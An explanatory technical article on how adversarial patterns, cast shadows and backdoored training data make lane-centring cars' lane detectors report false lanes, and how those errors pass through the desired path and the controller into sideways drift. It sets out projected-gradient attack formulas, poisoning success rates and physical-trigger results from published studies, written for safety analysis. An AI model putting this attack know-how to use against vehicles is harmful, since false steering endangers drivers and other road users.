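# How false lane perception from adversarial inputs leads to unsafe steering

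## How a lane-centring car turns a camera image into steering

Automated lane centring is a driver-assistance function that continuously steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. Tesla sells it as part of Autopilot and General Motors as part of Super Cruise. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, found market penetration above 50% in data on about 98 million passenger vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023, sold in the United States by nine carmakers. Production systems mostly find the lane with a front camera. The better ones pass the camera's images to a neural network, a program trained on examples instead of built from hand-written rules, and the car steers by the lane lines the network outputs.

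Neural networks can give badly wrong outputs for images that somebody has altered on purpose. In a lane-centring car, such an image can make the network report a false lane, meaning a lane line or lane shape that isn't on the road. Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, point out that this is more troublesome than detecting no lines at all. A system that finds no lines can raise an alarm, but an undefended system can't distinguish a false lane from a real one.

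Two related functions are easy to confuse with lane centring. Lane departure warning alerts the driver as the car nears the edge of the lane and never turns the wheel. Lane keep assist does steer, but only near the edges; around the middle of the lane it has a dead band in which it does nothing. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, single out continuous control as what sets lane centring apart. So a false lane that would cause a needless beep in a car with departure warning can move a lane-centring car straight away, even from the middle of the lane. (Research papers are loose with these names. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack*, wrote of a "lane-keeping assistance system"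 when they meant one that steers all the time.)

### One control cycle

A lane-centring car repeats the same short computation many times a second. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) describe the typical design in *Dirty Road Can Attack* and test it in openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from comma.ai that owners can add to an ordinary car.

The cycle starts with one frame from the front camera. Software crops the frame to the road surface and its lane lines, which usually sit near the centre and take up much less than the whole image. Nothing outside the crop affects the later steps.

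The cropped picture goes to the lane detector, which consists of a neural network and the post-processing that turns its output into lane-line curves. The network typically marks points on the lane lines, and a curve-fitting step then draws a smooth polynomial through them. Because lane lines hardly change shape between consecutive frames, many detectors also use information from earlier frames to steady the result. Other detectors work pixel by pixel. LaneNet, which Xu and colleagues used, sorts pixels into classes, one for each lane, and in parallel produces a yes-or-no map of where in the image a lane exists, called the lane existence pattern.

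The software uses the curves to compute a desired path, the line the car should follow. This path usually runs midway between the left and right lane lines, so its coefficients are the averages of those of the two curves. If the detector places only one of the lines a metre too far to the right at some distance ahead, the desired path moves half a metre to the right at that distance. Some systems deliberately depart from the midpoint. For example, Becker and colleagues note that on a bend the software may keep the car closer to the inside line, as human drivers tend to do.

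The lateral controller software then computes the steering angle needed to follow the desired path, commonly by one of two methods. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller corrects the steering according to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a simple model of the car to predict where various steering commands would take it, and picks those that best follow the path within the car's physical limits. The openpilot software that Sato and colleagues attacked used MPC.

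In the last step, the controller turns the steering wheel, and the designers limit how fast it can do so. In the openpilot set-up, the controller ran 100 times a second and could change the steering angle by at most 0.25° each time. Suppose one corrupted frame leads the controller to request 90°. Sato and colleagues calculate that the wheel can turn at most 1.25° before the next frame arrives, which at 72 km/h shifts the car sideways by no more than 0.3 mm. To cause harm, the error has to persist over many frames. The car moves during that time, so each new frame shows the road from a position that depends partly on the earlier errors. Engineers call a test that includes this feedback a closed-loop test.

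Other cars cap the steering torque instead of the angle. Becker and colleagues describe systems that limit the torque they request from the power steering to, for example, 3 newton-metres in either direction, which is weak enough for the driver to overpower by hand. The limit also prevents these systems from following tight bends.

openpilot no longer uses this design. According to comma.ai's release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, the company began in 2021 to ship driving models that learn the whole task from camera image to path, without reference to lane lines. A release before 0.10 had already removed MPC from the car's steering software, according to the *openpilot 0.10* notes. The numbers from 2020 therefore apply to the older design, in which a lane detector feeds a separate controller.

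### The driver's part

SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's standard vocabulary, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Level 1 covers help with either steering or speed, so lane centring on its own is Level 1. Level 2 covers both at once, while a human driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Drivers commonly use lane centring together with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a distance to the car in front, and the combination is Level 2. The driver's duties change most at Level 3, where the driver may stop watching the road while the system is on but must still take over when the car signals.

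Below that step, the law and the manuals treat the person behind the wheel as fully the driver. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) gives someone using lane centring much the same responsibilities as someone in a car without it. Functions that act only briefly do not change this either. The 2018 edition of SAE's taxonomy excludes crash-avoidance features from "driving automation" because a brief intervention does not relieve the driver of any part of the task. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it computes that a collision is imminent, is one such feature, and a car at any level may have it.

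A car can check that the driver is engaged by using a torque sensor to detect hands on the steering wheel and an inward-facing camera to follow the driver's gaze. Becker and colleagues assume that a Level 1 or Level 2 system switches itself off when these sensors detect a disengaged driver, and they cite one owner's manual for a system that may warn and then disengage within five seconds. The driver can also end or suspend lane centring at any time with a switch, and in many cars by braking, signalling or steering sharply, although carmakers have no common response to those inputs.

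The attentive driver sets the standard for success in research on attacks. Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car left its lane before an attentive driver could be expected to react, for which they allowed 2.5 seconds.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an image or scene deliberately altered to make a neural network give a wrong output. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "adversarial example" for a sample that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose, and "evasion" for attacks of this kind on a deployed model. Most early research dealt with classification, where the network gives a wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, whereas a lane detector under attack outputs a curve in the wrong place.

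Studies differ in what they let the attacker change, and their results mean little without that information. In a bounded attack, the attacker may change every pixel *i* by an amount *δᵢ* no larger than a small limit *ε* in either direction, so |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε*. Xu and colleagues set *ε* at 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3%, which a person would have trouble noticing. They compare this attacker to one who corrupts the camera's digital signal or puts a filter over its lens.

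A patch attack changes only a limited region of the image or scene. The perturbation *δᵢ* is zero outside that region, and the pixels inside it may take any value. This is a more natural way to describe an attack on a road, since someone who alters part of the scene cannot control the rest of the image and needs to keep the change faint only to avoid suspicion. Such an attack is difficult because the altered region grows and moves across the image as the car approaches, and its effect has to survive changes in distance, angle and light as well as the camera's limits. NIST calls attacks that meet such conditions physically realizable. Researchers have shown that lane centring is vulnerable to them, most recently with cast shadows in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024).

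In data poisoning, the attacker adds or modifies training examples, so the fault is in the network before the car leaves the factory. In one variety, the backdoor, the attacker plants a pattern in the training examples and later shows the same pattern to the trained network, which requires access both during and after training. Xu and colleagues and Sato and colleagues did not tamper with training. A patch can fool a network even if the carmaker has vetted every training image.

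Studies also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture (how the network's layers fit together) and its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). With these, the attacker can calculate how a small change to any pixel would shift the output and refine the alteration step by step. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between. A black-box attacker can still succeed, because an adversarial input built against one network often works on another that does the same job.

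Sato and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the system. They justify this by noting that some production systems are open source and that other researchers had already reverse-engineered Tesla's Autopilot. NIST gives a more general reason for such white-box tests: they measure a system against the worst case. A high success rate is evidence that the weakness exists and can be severe, but much weaker evidence of how likely anyone is to exploit it. Worst-case testing matters even more for defences. Any defence should be tested against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and works around it. NIST notes that researchers in the field have repeatedly published defences that stronger attacks later broke.

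No part of the car malfunctions in these attacks on a finished network. The camera accurately records the altered scene, the network runs as its developers built it, and the controller follows the path it receives. Becker and colleagues, who studied malfunctioning electronics, excluded this kind of incorrect perception from their study and said it needed a separate analysis.

### How far is too far

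The distance that separates a well-centred car from trouble is small. If *L* is the width of the lane and *C* the width of the car, a car in the exact centre touches the line after it has moved sideways by (*L* − *C*)/2. For an American highway lane 3.6 m wide and a Toyota RAV4, which measures about 2.13 m with its mirrors, Sato and colleagues get 0.735 m. On a local road, with narrower lanes, they get only 0.285 m. (Their first paper used 0.745 m for the highway, so the figures do not match exactly across studies.)

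When a car has moved 0.735 m sideways, only its mirror has reached the lane line. Whether the car hits anything depends on what is in the next lane or beyond the edge of the road. The figure is therefore a threshold for leaving the lane, not a crash rate.

Human drivers do not always keep to the centre of the lane, so a recorded drive may start with the car already off to one side. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) therefore runs each case with and without the attack and compares the two. Lateral deviation in this sense is the sideways distance, in metres, between the car's actual track and the one it would have taken without the error.

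A car travelling at 72 km/h, or 20 metres a second, covers 50 m in 2.5 seconds. It can drift 0.735 m sideways over that distance without any violent movement, by pointing a steady 0.84° away from the direction of the road.

Whether an altered scene ends in a crash depends first on what the lane detector reports from the altered image, and then on how that report changes the desired path, the controller's commands and the steering, frame after frame, as the car moves. It also depends on whether the driver, the emergency brake, a check on the detected lines or a tighter steering limit can stop the error in the second or two available. If none of these works every time, engineers still need to establish what they can argue about the remaining risk in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

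## How an adversarial input makes the detector report a false lane

### What the detector outputs

For every frame, a lane detector has to determine which lane lines are present and where each one runs. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, write the result as a list of pairs, (*l*₁, *e*₁), (*l*₂, *e*₂) and so on, where *lᵢ* is a sequence of points along lane line *i* and *eᵢ* is an existence flag, set to 1 if the detector reports the line as present and 0 if it doesn't. The network in *Lane detection in complex scenes based on end-to-end neural network* (2020), for example, looks for four lines, because driving depends mainly on the car's own lane and the lanes beside it. Flags of 1 1 1 1 mean it found all four.

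Many detectors get the points from a lane map, which gives the probability that each pixel lies on a lane line. The post-processing software picks the most probable pixel in each row, or in every few rows, and fits a curve through the picks. The curve is often a cubic polynomial, *x* = *ay*³ + *by*² + *cy* + *d*, where *y* is the row of the image and *x* the column. The software then represents the line by these four coefficients, which contain no other information about how it looked.

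### Four families of detector

Researchers usually sort lane detectors into four families by the form of the network's output. In each family, a different part of that output determines whether the detector reports a line.

Segmentation detectors classify every pixel. *Spatial As Deep* (2017) introduced SCNN and reports that it won a 2017 lane-detection challenge with an accuracy of 96.53%. SCNN passes information along the rows and columns of the image so that it can fill in a line that other cars partly hide. One output assigns pixels to lane lines, and another predicts whether each line exists. LaneNet, from *Towards End-to-End Lane Detection* (2018), has no separate output for whether each line exists. It maps which pixels belong to lane lines and gives each of those pixels a short list of numbers, which training makes similar for pixels on the same line and dissimilar for pixels on different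 lines. The software then groups similar pixels, and each group is a line. The lines LaneNet reports therefore depend on the map, so an attacker who controls it can determine which lines are reported.

Row-wise detectors rely on the fact that a lane line normally crosses each row of the image only once. For each line and each row, the network chooses one position from left to right. This takes less computation than full segmentation. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* cites more than 300 frames a second for the row-wise detector UltraFast, against 75 for a segmentation detector of similar accuracy. In UltraFast, each row also has a "no line here" option, and a line counts as present if enough rows return a position.

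Anchor-based detectors, of which LaneATT is the best known, start from a large set of candidate lines called anchors, most of them straight. For each candidate, the network outputs a probability that it matches a real lane line and sideways offsets that adjust its shape. The software reports a candidate as a lane line only if its probability is high enough.

Curve-fitting detectors output the polynomial's coefficients directly, without first producing a map. PolyLaneNet also assigns each curve a confidence score, which determines whether it reports the line. The openpilot version that researchers attacked in 2020 used this kind of detector, which is light enough to run on a smartphone-like device. These detectors are biased towards straight lines because most lane lines in the training images are straight.

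*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a fifth family, which finds separate key points and then joins them into lines. PINet, from *Key Points Estimation and Point Instance Segmentation Approach for Lane Detection* (2020), gives each possible point a confidence value and groups the points much as LaneNet groups pixels.

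In all of these designs, whether the detector reports a line depends on a number that the network computes from the same image it uses to compute the line's shape. That number is not independent evidence that the line is real, so an attacker who can alter the image may be able to change both the number and the shape.

### Moving the output towards a chosen pattern

Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its errors on a fixed set of images. An attacker can use the same procedure to adjust an image instead, keeping the parameters fixed, until the network reports a false lane. The standard method is projected gradient descent.

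The attacker first draws a target map *t*. Its value *tⱼ* is 1 at every output pixel *j* where the false line should appear and 0 everywhere else, including along the real lines. A loss function *L* then measures how far the network's actual map is from the target. For a lane-or-not map the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

*L*(*δ*) = −Σⱼ [*tⱼ* log *pⱼ* + (1 − *tⱼ*) log(1 − *pⱼ*)]

Here *δ* is the perturbation, the list of changes to the original image *x*, and *pⱼ* is the probability of "lane" that the network gives output pixel *j* when it receives *x* + *δ*. The sum runs over all output pixels. For example, a pixel on a real lane line that the attacker wants to erase may start with a probability of 0.99 and contribute −log 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss. Once the probability falls to 0.01, the pixel contributes only about 0.01.

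To reduce the loss, the attacker repeats one update:

*δ*′ = Π[*δ* − *α* · sign(∇*L*(*δ*))]

- *δ*′ is the new perturbation and *δ* the one from the previous step. The process starts from zero or from faint random noise.
- ∇*L*(*δ*) is the gradient. It has one entry for each brightness value in the image, and the entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up.
- sign(·) keeps only the direction of each entry, as +1, 0 or −1.
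- *α* is the step size. The minus sign in front of it makes each step reduce the loss.
- Π is the projection that gives the method its name. It resets any change larger than the limit *ε* to *ε*, and any change below −*ε* to −*ε*. The software also keeps the altered brightness between black and white.

Suppose *ε* is 8/255 of the brightness range and *α* is 2/255. If brightening a pixel would increase the loss, each step darkens it by 2/255. After four steps in the same direction, the pixel reaches the limit, and the projection keeps it there. Other pixels may reverse direction partway through, because the gradient changes as the rest of the image changes. The attacker stops when the loss no longer falls.

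Changes of 3% can erase a painted line because there are so many of them. Let *z* be the network's raw score for one output pixel, before it becomes a probability, and let *gᵢ* be the rate at which *z* changes with input value *i*. For small perturbations, *z* changes by about Σ *gᵢδᵢ*, and the largest change within the limit is *ε* Σ |*gᵢ*|. Suppose 30,000 brightness values around the pixel each have a *gᵢ* with a magnitude of 0.01. Together they can move the score by 30,000 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 9.4, which is enough to raise the probability of "lane" from 1% to 99%. A real network doesn't behave so simply, and one altered image has to produce the intended result at every output pixel, so the attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

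### The whole-image attack on LaneNet

Xu and colleagues ran this attack on LaneNet in 2021. They trained the network on TuSimple, a public set of road images taken from the front of a car, with 3,626 images for training and 2,782 for testing. Their copy came within 2% of the accuracy that LaneNet's developers had reported, so the detector was working normally before the attack. They targeted the lane-or-not map, changing each input pixel by at most 8/255.

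Nearly every attack succeeded. All traces of the real lanes vanished from the output, and the false lanes matched the chosen ones with a mean intersection over union (IoU) of 0.720. IoU is the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. For thin shapes such as lane lines, 0.720 is a close match. If a line five pixels wide is one pixel to the side of its target, the two share four of the six pixel columns they cover, which gives an IoU of only 0.67. Xu and colleagues also found that the false lanes matched their targets better than LaneNet's output on clean images matched the real lanes.

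The clean-up and curve-fitting steps in post-processing then brought the false lane even closer to the attacker's target, making the two almost identical. Curve fitting removes stray pixels and ragged edges, which helps in ordinary driving, but here it also removed the small irregularities that might have marked the lane as false.

This is strong evidence of what a small change to the whole image can do to one network, but much weaker evidence about cars, because the tests used separate still images, with no steering and no movement from frame to frame. LaneNet was also a 2018 design, and the attacker had full access to its parameters. When the same researchers limited the attacker to a patch of the image, the false pattern stayed close to the patch.

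### Results for the other families

In 2021, *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* compared one detector from each of the four families, using attacks that altered the road surface in the image. In 40 simulated highway scenarios, the openpilot 0.7.0 controller steered a car using each detector's output. An attack again succeeded if it made the car deviate laterally by more than 0.735 m within 2.5 seconds, this time in the direction the attacker chose.

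| Detector | Family | Optimised pattern, full knowledge of the network | Single added line, no knowledge of its internals | Failures without any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | Anchor-based | 78% | 90% | 20% |
| SCNN | Segmentation | 78% | 58% | 30% |
| UltraFast | Row-wise | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| PolyLaneNet | Curve-fitting | 48% | 30% | 5% |

The added line is a cruder attack than the optimised pattern, but it worked better against LaneATT and UltraFast. In *WIP*, a 2022 workshop version of the study, Sato and Chen suggest that LaneATT's straight candidate lines may make it especially sensitive to any straight mark. They also suggest that UltraFast, which handles each image row separately, may rely too much on local detail, whereas SCNN can use wider regularities, such as lane lines running roughly parallel.

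Both explanations are guesses, since one detector can't represent a whole family. The failures without any attack also complicate the comparison. On unaltered roads, SCNN's simulated car strayed more than 0.735 m from the human driver's track in 30% of cases. PolyLaneNet's good result also needs caution, because its weaknesses were there but harder to find by searching on it directly. The best line that the researchers found that way pushed PolyLaneNet's car too far, in either direction, in 48% of scenarios, while lines they had found on LaneATT did so in 90%.

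Newer detectors still mistake other shapes for lane lines, even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues tested seven detectors, including two recent anchor-based ones, on simulated roads with shadows, reflections, traffic and damaged surfaces. Accuracy, the share of true lane points placed correctly, fell by 5.27 percentage points on average. The F1 score, which counts whole lines and penalises both false and missed ones, fell by 10.49 points. Under the most severe conditions, accuracy fell by 19.07 points and F1 by 33.89. Accuracy alone can fail to reveal an added lane, because a detector can find every true point and still report a line that isn't there.

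### Why a plausible false lane is worse than a missing one

Xu and colleagues expect a missing lane to trigger an alarm. This alarm depends on the existence flags, because the software has no lines to follow if all the flags are 0. A false lane comes with a flag of 1 and a smooth curve, so the rest of the software receives what it would on an ordinary road. Their remedy was a separate network that checks each detected line before the car uses it.

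A missing line is the safer error only if the software notices that it is missing, and it may not notice when only one line is gone. Lane centring needs to know which two lines bound the car's own lane, and according to *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, a detector may mistake the far line of the next lane for the near one. Suppose this happens on the left of a car in a lane 3.6 m wide, with another lane of the same width beside it. The detected left boundary moves 3.6 m outwards, so the midpoint between the two boundaries moves 1.8 m to the left. The detector still reports two lines, so a check on the number of lines would not trigger a warning.

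### Kinds of false lane

False patterns fall into five basic kinds, according to what happens to the points and the existence flag: missing, shifted, rotated, bent and added lanes. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for the first three and for straightening, which is one form of bending. The general definition by Liao and colleagues includes added lanes, which are lines with a flag of 1 where the true flag is 0.

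| Kind | Reported points | Existence flag | Likely effect on the desired path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | A sequence of points where the road has no line | 0 becomes 1 | None, unless the software takes the new line as a boundary of the car's lane |
| Missing | No points | 1 becomes 0 | No path, or a path based on the wrong pair of lines |
| Shifted | Every point moves sideways in the image by the same number of pixels, *β* | Stays 1 | The path moves to one side |
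| Rotated | The first point stays and the others turn about it by an angle | Stays 1 | The path heads out of the lane |
| Bent | The near points stay and the far ones follow a different curve | Stays 1 | The path is right near the car and wrong further ahead |

An attack can combine these effects. The whole-image attack on LaneNet removed the real lines and added others in the same step. An attack can also make the detector report a real bend as straight, so that the car may continue straight where the road turns, or report a false bend on a straight road, which steers the car out of its lane. Sato and colleagues designed their original attack on openpilot to produce a false bend.

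The names describe what happens in the image, but the geometry is different once the software converts pixels into metres. On a flat road, for a camera that points straight ahead, a point *Z* metres ahead that appears *u* pixels from the centre of the image lies about *uZ*/*f* metres to the side, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. A shift of *β* pixels therefore adds *βZ*/*f* metres, so a lane shifted sideways in the image is rotated by a constant angle on the road. If *f* is 1,000, a shift of 60 pixels moves the line by 1.2 m at a distance of 20 m and by 3 m at 50 m.

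Shifted, rotated and bent lanes leave every flag at its correct value. A safeguard that looks only at whether lines exist can't detect them.

### False lanes from a backdoor

An attacker who can tamper with the training images doesn't need to compute a new perturbation for each scene. In a backdoor attack, some training images contain a planted pattern, called a trigger, and have false lane labels. The network learns from them to report the false lane whenever the trigger is in view. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) described the first such attack on lane detection with a physical trigger. The 2024 attack whose formulas appear above used a trigger with no fixed shape, so that it would still work as the car's viewpoint and the weather changed.

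In 2025, Liao and colleagues developed DBALD, an attack that uses an image generator to blend the trigger into the training scene. They assumed that the attacker could alter the training data and knew which detector the carmaker would use. They tested whether the attack could make four detectors report lanes as shifted, missing or rotated. The table gives the results on CULane, a large set of images, mostly of complex city driving.

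| Detector | Missing | Shifted | Rotated | Accuracy on clean images, before and after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT (anchor-based) | 81.65% | 74.19% | 73.45% | 75.01%, 74.20% |
| ADNet (anchor-based) | 66.49% | 68.17% | 64.82% | 85.51%, 82.37% |
| SCNN (segmentation) | 76.19% | 68.69% | 67.34% | 69.75%, 68.75% |
| RESA (segmentation) | 78.15% | 76.86% | 65.15% | 78.98%, 77.39% |

These success rates measure errors in the detected lanes, not how often cars left their lane. For missing lanes, the rate is the share of lines that disappeared. For shifted and rotated lanes, it is the share of points that landed within 20 pixels of the attacker's false position. The false shift was 60 pixels, so if the detector ignored the trigger and found the true line, those points would not count as attack successes.

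Poisoning reduced accuracy on clean images by about one to three percentage points (last column), so a carmaker's ordinary acceptance test might not flag the tampering. LaneATT drew the shifted lane about as accurately as the real one, placing 74.19% of points where the attacker wanted them when the trigger was present and 74.20% correctly on clean images. ADNet resisted better, with an average attack success rate about 16 points below its clean accuracy. On TuSimple's simpler highway images, where the researchers tested only missing and shifted lanes, attack success rates ran from 72% to nearly 97%.

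Missing lanes were the easiest error to produce on three of the four detectors in the CULane test. Liao and colleagues still rate shifted and rotated lanes as more dangerous, because these errors change the car's course. Their rating is consistent with the argument about alarms that Xu's group made four years earlier.

The same researchers then took 100 photographs on closed roads, by day and by night, with a real object as the trigger. The poisoned LaneATT reported the shifted lane with a success rate of 57%. It had no further training on images of those roads, which probably explains much of the drop from 74%. Software-generated rain, blur and obstructions reduced the rate to between 45% and 49%, and a second kind of trigger reached 62% on 50 photographs. These results show that the trigger works outside the dataset. But the detector only processed photographs and did not steer a car, so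 57% is not the chance of a lane departure.

Removing the backdoor proved difficult. Another 50 rounds of training on clean images only reduced the lane-shifting attack's success rate on LaneATT from 74.19% to 63.68%. Pruning, which deletes units from the network to try to remove those that respond to the trigger, lowered it to 15.87% after 400 of the 512 units in one layer were deleted. By then, accuracy on clean images had fallen from 74.20% to 21.19%, too low for safe steering. Carefully controlling who can alter the training data looks more promising than repairing the detector later, although even a small lapse could matter, because the attack on LaneATT still succeeded 64% of the time when only 1% of the training images were poisoned.

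## From detected lane lines to sideways movement of the car

A false lane is a curve in the car's software, and it is harmless until it affects the steering. The software that turns the curve into steering doesn't use the camera image, so it can't compare the lines with the road.

### Building the desired path

Many detectors report lane lines as they appear in the camera image, but steering needs positions in metres. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022) connected four such detectors to openpilot's controller. The connecting software first projects the lines into a bird's-eye view. The researchers set up this projection by hand for each stretch of road because the camera's position and the tilt of the ground varied. The software then averages the lines into a path and passes it to the controller, along with the car's speed and current steering angle.

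The openpilot version that Sato and colleagues mainly tested, 0.7.0 from December 2019, used a more elaborate rule. For each frame its network output three curves: the left line, the right line and a predicted driving path, which is the network's direct estimate of where a human would drive. Each curve had 192 points a metre apart, an uncertainty value for every point and one confidence score for the whole curve. The software combined the three according to these scores. As *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) explains, low confidence in the lane lines shifts the desired path towards the predicted path, and high confidence shifts it towards the middle of the detected lane. In simplified form:

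*d*(*x*) = *c* · *m*(*x*) + (1 − *c*) · *p*(*x*)

Here *d*(*x*) is the sideways position of the desired path *x* metres ahead, *m*(*x*) is the midpoint between the detected lines, *p*(*x*) is the predicted path, and *c* is the confidence in the lines, from 0 to 1. Suppose a false line moves the midpoint 0.5 m to the right, the predicted path is still correct and *c* is 0.9. The desired path then moves 0.45 m, so the correct prediction removes only a tenth of the error.

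Even that small correction is unreliable, because the predicted path, confidence scores and existence flags all come from the same image as the lane lines.

### When one line is missing or false

On ordinary roads, paint wears away and other cars hide it, so a lane-centring system that needed both lines at all times would keep switching off. Huang and Teller (2010) describe a lane as a centreline plus a half-width, which lets software use one visible boundary to estimate where the other must be. A simple rule of this kind is:

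*m* = [*c*ₗ(*l* + *W*/2) + *c*ᵣ(*r* − *W*/2)] / (*c*ₗ + *c*ᵣ)

The left and right lines are at positions *l* and *r*, measured as positive to the right. *W* is the expected lane width, and *c*ₗ and *c*ᵣ are the lines' confidence scores. When the two scores are equal, *W* cancels out and the rule gives the midpoint between the lines. The table applies the rule to a car in the centre of a 3.6 m lane, so the correct answer is always zero.

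| What the detector reports | Confidence, left and right | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Both lines correct | 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
| Left line correct, right line missing | 0.9, 0 | 0 |
| Left line correct, right line 1 m too far right | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5 m |
| Same, but the left line is faint | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.75 m |
| Left line missing, right line 1 m too far right | 0, 0.9 | 1 m |
| Both lines 1 m too far right | 0.9, 0.9 | 1 m |
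| Left line 1 m too far left, right line 1 m too far right | 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |

The rule works well when one line is missing, provided the remaining line is real. A false remaining line has no second line to be averaged with, so its whole error goes into the path. Erasing one line and moving the other therefore shifts the path twice as far as moving one line alone.

The last row shows that large errors in the detected lines can also cancel out. If both lines shift to the right but stay parallel to the real ones, the resulting path is too far right. It still points along the road, so the car can settle into a new position instead of heading out of the lane. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* suggests that the car can stay centred as long as the detected lines are parallel to the real ones, which is not true if both lines have shifted the same way.

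Ordinary accuracy scores don't capture this difference. A detected point counts as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true one, whether it is just in front of the car, where it matters most for steering, or far away. On unaltered still images in the same study, LaneATT was the most accurate on the two lines of the car's own lane, at 94%, and PolyLaneNet the least, at 72%. Yet the simulated car using PolyLaneNet left its lane least often under attack. The researchers noticed that PolyLaneNet's lines usually stayed roughly parallel to the real ones even when they were too far off to count as correct.

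### From path error to steering angle

The lateral controller uses the cross-track error and the heading error, which *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) defines for a small test vehicle. The cross-track error is the sideways distance from the car to the centreline it should follow, and the heading error is the angle between the car's direction and the lane's. In practice, software has to measure both from the detected lane. If a car follows a false lane perfectly, its software therefore calculates a cross-track error of zero while the car's lateral deviation on the road keeps growing.

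A PID controller computes the steering angle *δ* from the cross-track error *e*:

*δ* = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t* + *K*_d(d*e*/d*t*)

The three *K* values are gains, which engineers tune to set how strongly the car responds. The first term steers towards the path. The second, the integral term, adds up past errors to remove a small offset that would otherwise remain. The third slows the approach so that the car doesn't swing past the path. *An Optimized Density-Based Lane Keeping System for A Cost-Efficient Autonomous Vehicle Platform* (2025) uses a similar controller on a small robot that follows the average of two lane curves, but replaces the third term with a gain multiplied by the tangent of the heading error. In both designs, the integral term keeps part of the error after a false lane disappears, until the car has spent some time with an error in the opposite direction.

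Other steering rules use the car's geometry directly. Pure pursuit, which the 2026 Auriga vehicle also has, steers along a circular arc to a point on the path some distance ahead. For small angles the rule is *δ* ≈ 2*Ls*/*ℓ*², where *δ* is the angle of the front wheels, *L* is the wheelbase (the distance between the front and rear axles), *ℓ* is the distance to the chosen point and *s* is how far that point lies to the side of the car's straight-ahead direction. Suppose a false line has moved the path 0.5 m to the right at 20 m. With a wheelbase of 2.7 m, the front wheels turn by 2 × 2.7 × 0.5 / 20² = 0.00675 radians, or 0.39°. With a 15:1 steering ratio, that is about 5.8° at the steering wheel. The car follows an arc with a radius of 400 m, which would feel like a gentle bend.

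Model predictive control has no fixed formula for the steering angle. It searches for the series of future commands with the lowest total cost. *Automatic Parameter Tuning of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024) gives a typical cost function for lane keeping:

*J* = Σₖ [*w*₁*d*ₖ² + *w*₂(Δ*θ*ₖ)² + *w*₃(Δ*κ*ₖ)² + *w*₄(Δ*κ*′ₖ)² + *w*₅*u*ₖ²]

- The sum runs over the future time steps *k*, up to the planning horizon.
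- *d*ₖ is the sideways distance from the path at step *k*.
- Δ*θ*ₖ is the difference between the car's heading and the direction of the path.
- Δ*κ*ₖ is the difference between the curvature of the car's track and that of the path, and Δ*κ*′ₖ is the difference between the rates at which those curvatures change.
- *u*ₖ is the control command, whose cost discourages abrupt steering.
- The weights *w*₁ to *w*₅ set how much each term counts.

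Because the distance is squared, being 1 m from the path is penalized four times as heavily as being 0.5 m from it. The search must also stay within limits, which in openpilot covered the car's heading and the maximum steering angle. After each search, the controller uses only the start of the plan, then plans again from new measurements. Openpilot 0.7.0 did this every 50 ms, starting each search from the previous solution.

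A large *w*₁ makes the car follow the path closely, even if the path is false. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026) improves on an earlier controller that left the car slightly off its intended line on bends, and reduces that steady error almost to zero in simulation. If the detected lane were false, this precision would also bring the car closer to the wrong line.

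In *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision* (2025), a controller that treats the estimated road edges as exact uses all the space between them and can approach or cross the real edges. A version that accounts for perception errors keeps a safety margin by staying closer to the estimated centreline. This should help when the estimated edges are slightly wrong, but not when an attacker has moved the estimated centreline.

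### From steering angle to sideways movement

Researchers usually work out the car's movement with the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that both roll without slipping sideways. If *v* is the speed, *ψ* the angle between the car and the lane, *x* the distance along the lane and *y* the distance across it, then:

d*x*/d*t* = *v* cos *ψ*

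d*y*/d*t* = *v* sin *ψ*

d*ψ*/d*t* = (*v*/*L*) tan *δ*

For small angles in radians, sin *ψ* is nearly equal to *ψ* and tan *δ* to *δ*. The second and third equations then combine into a single one for the sideways acceleration *a*:

*a* = *v*²*δ*/*L*

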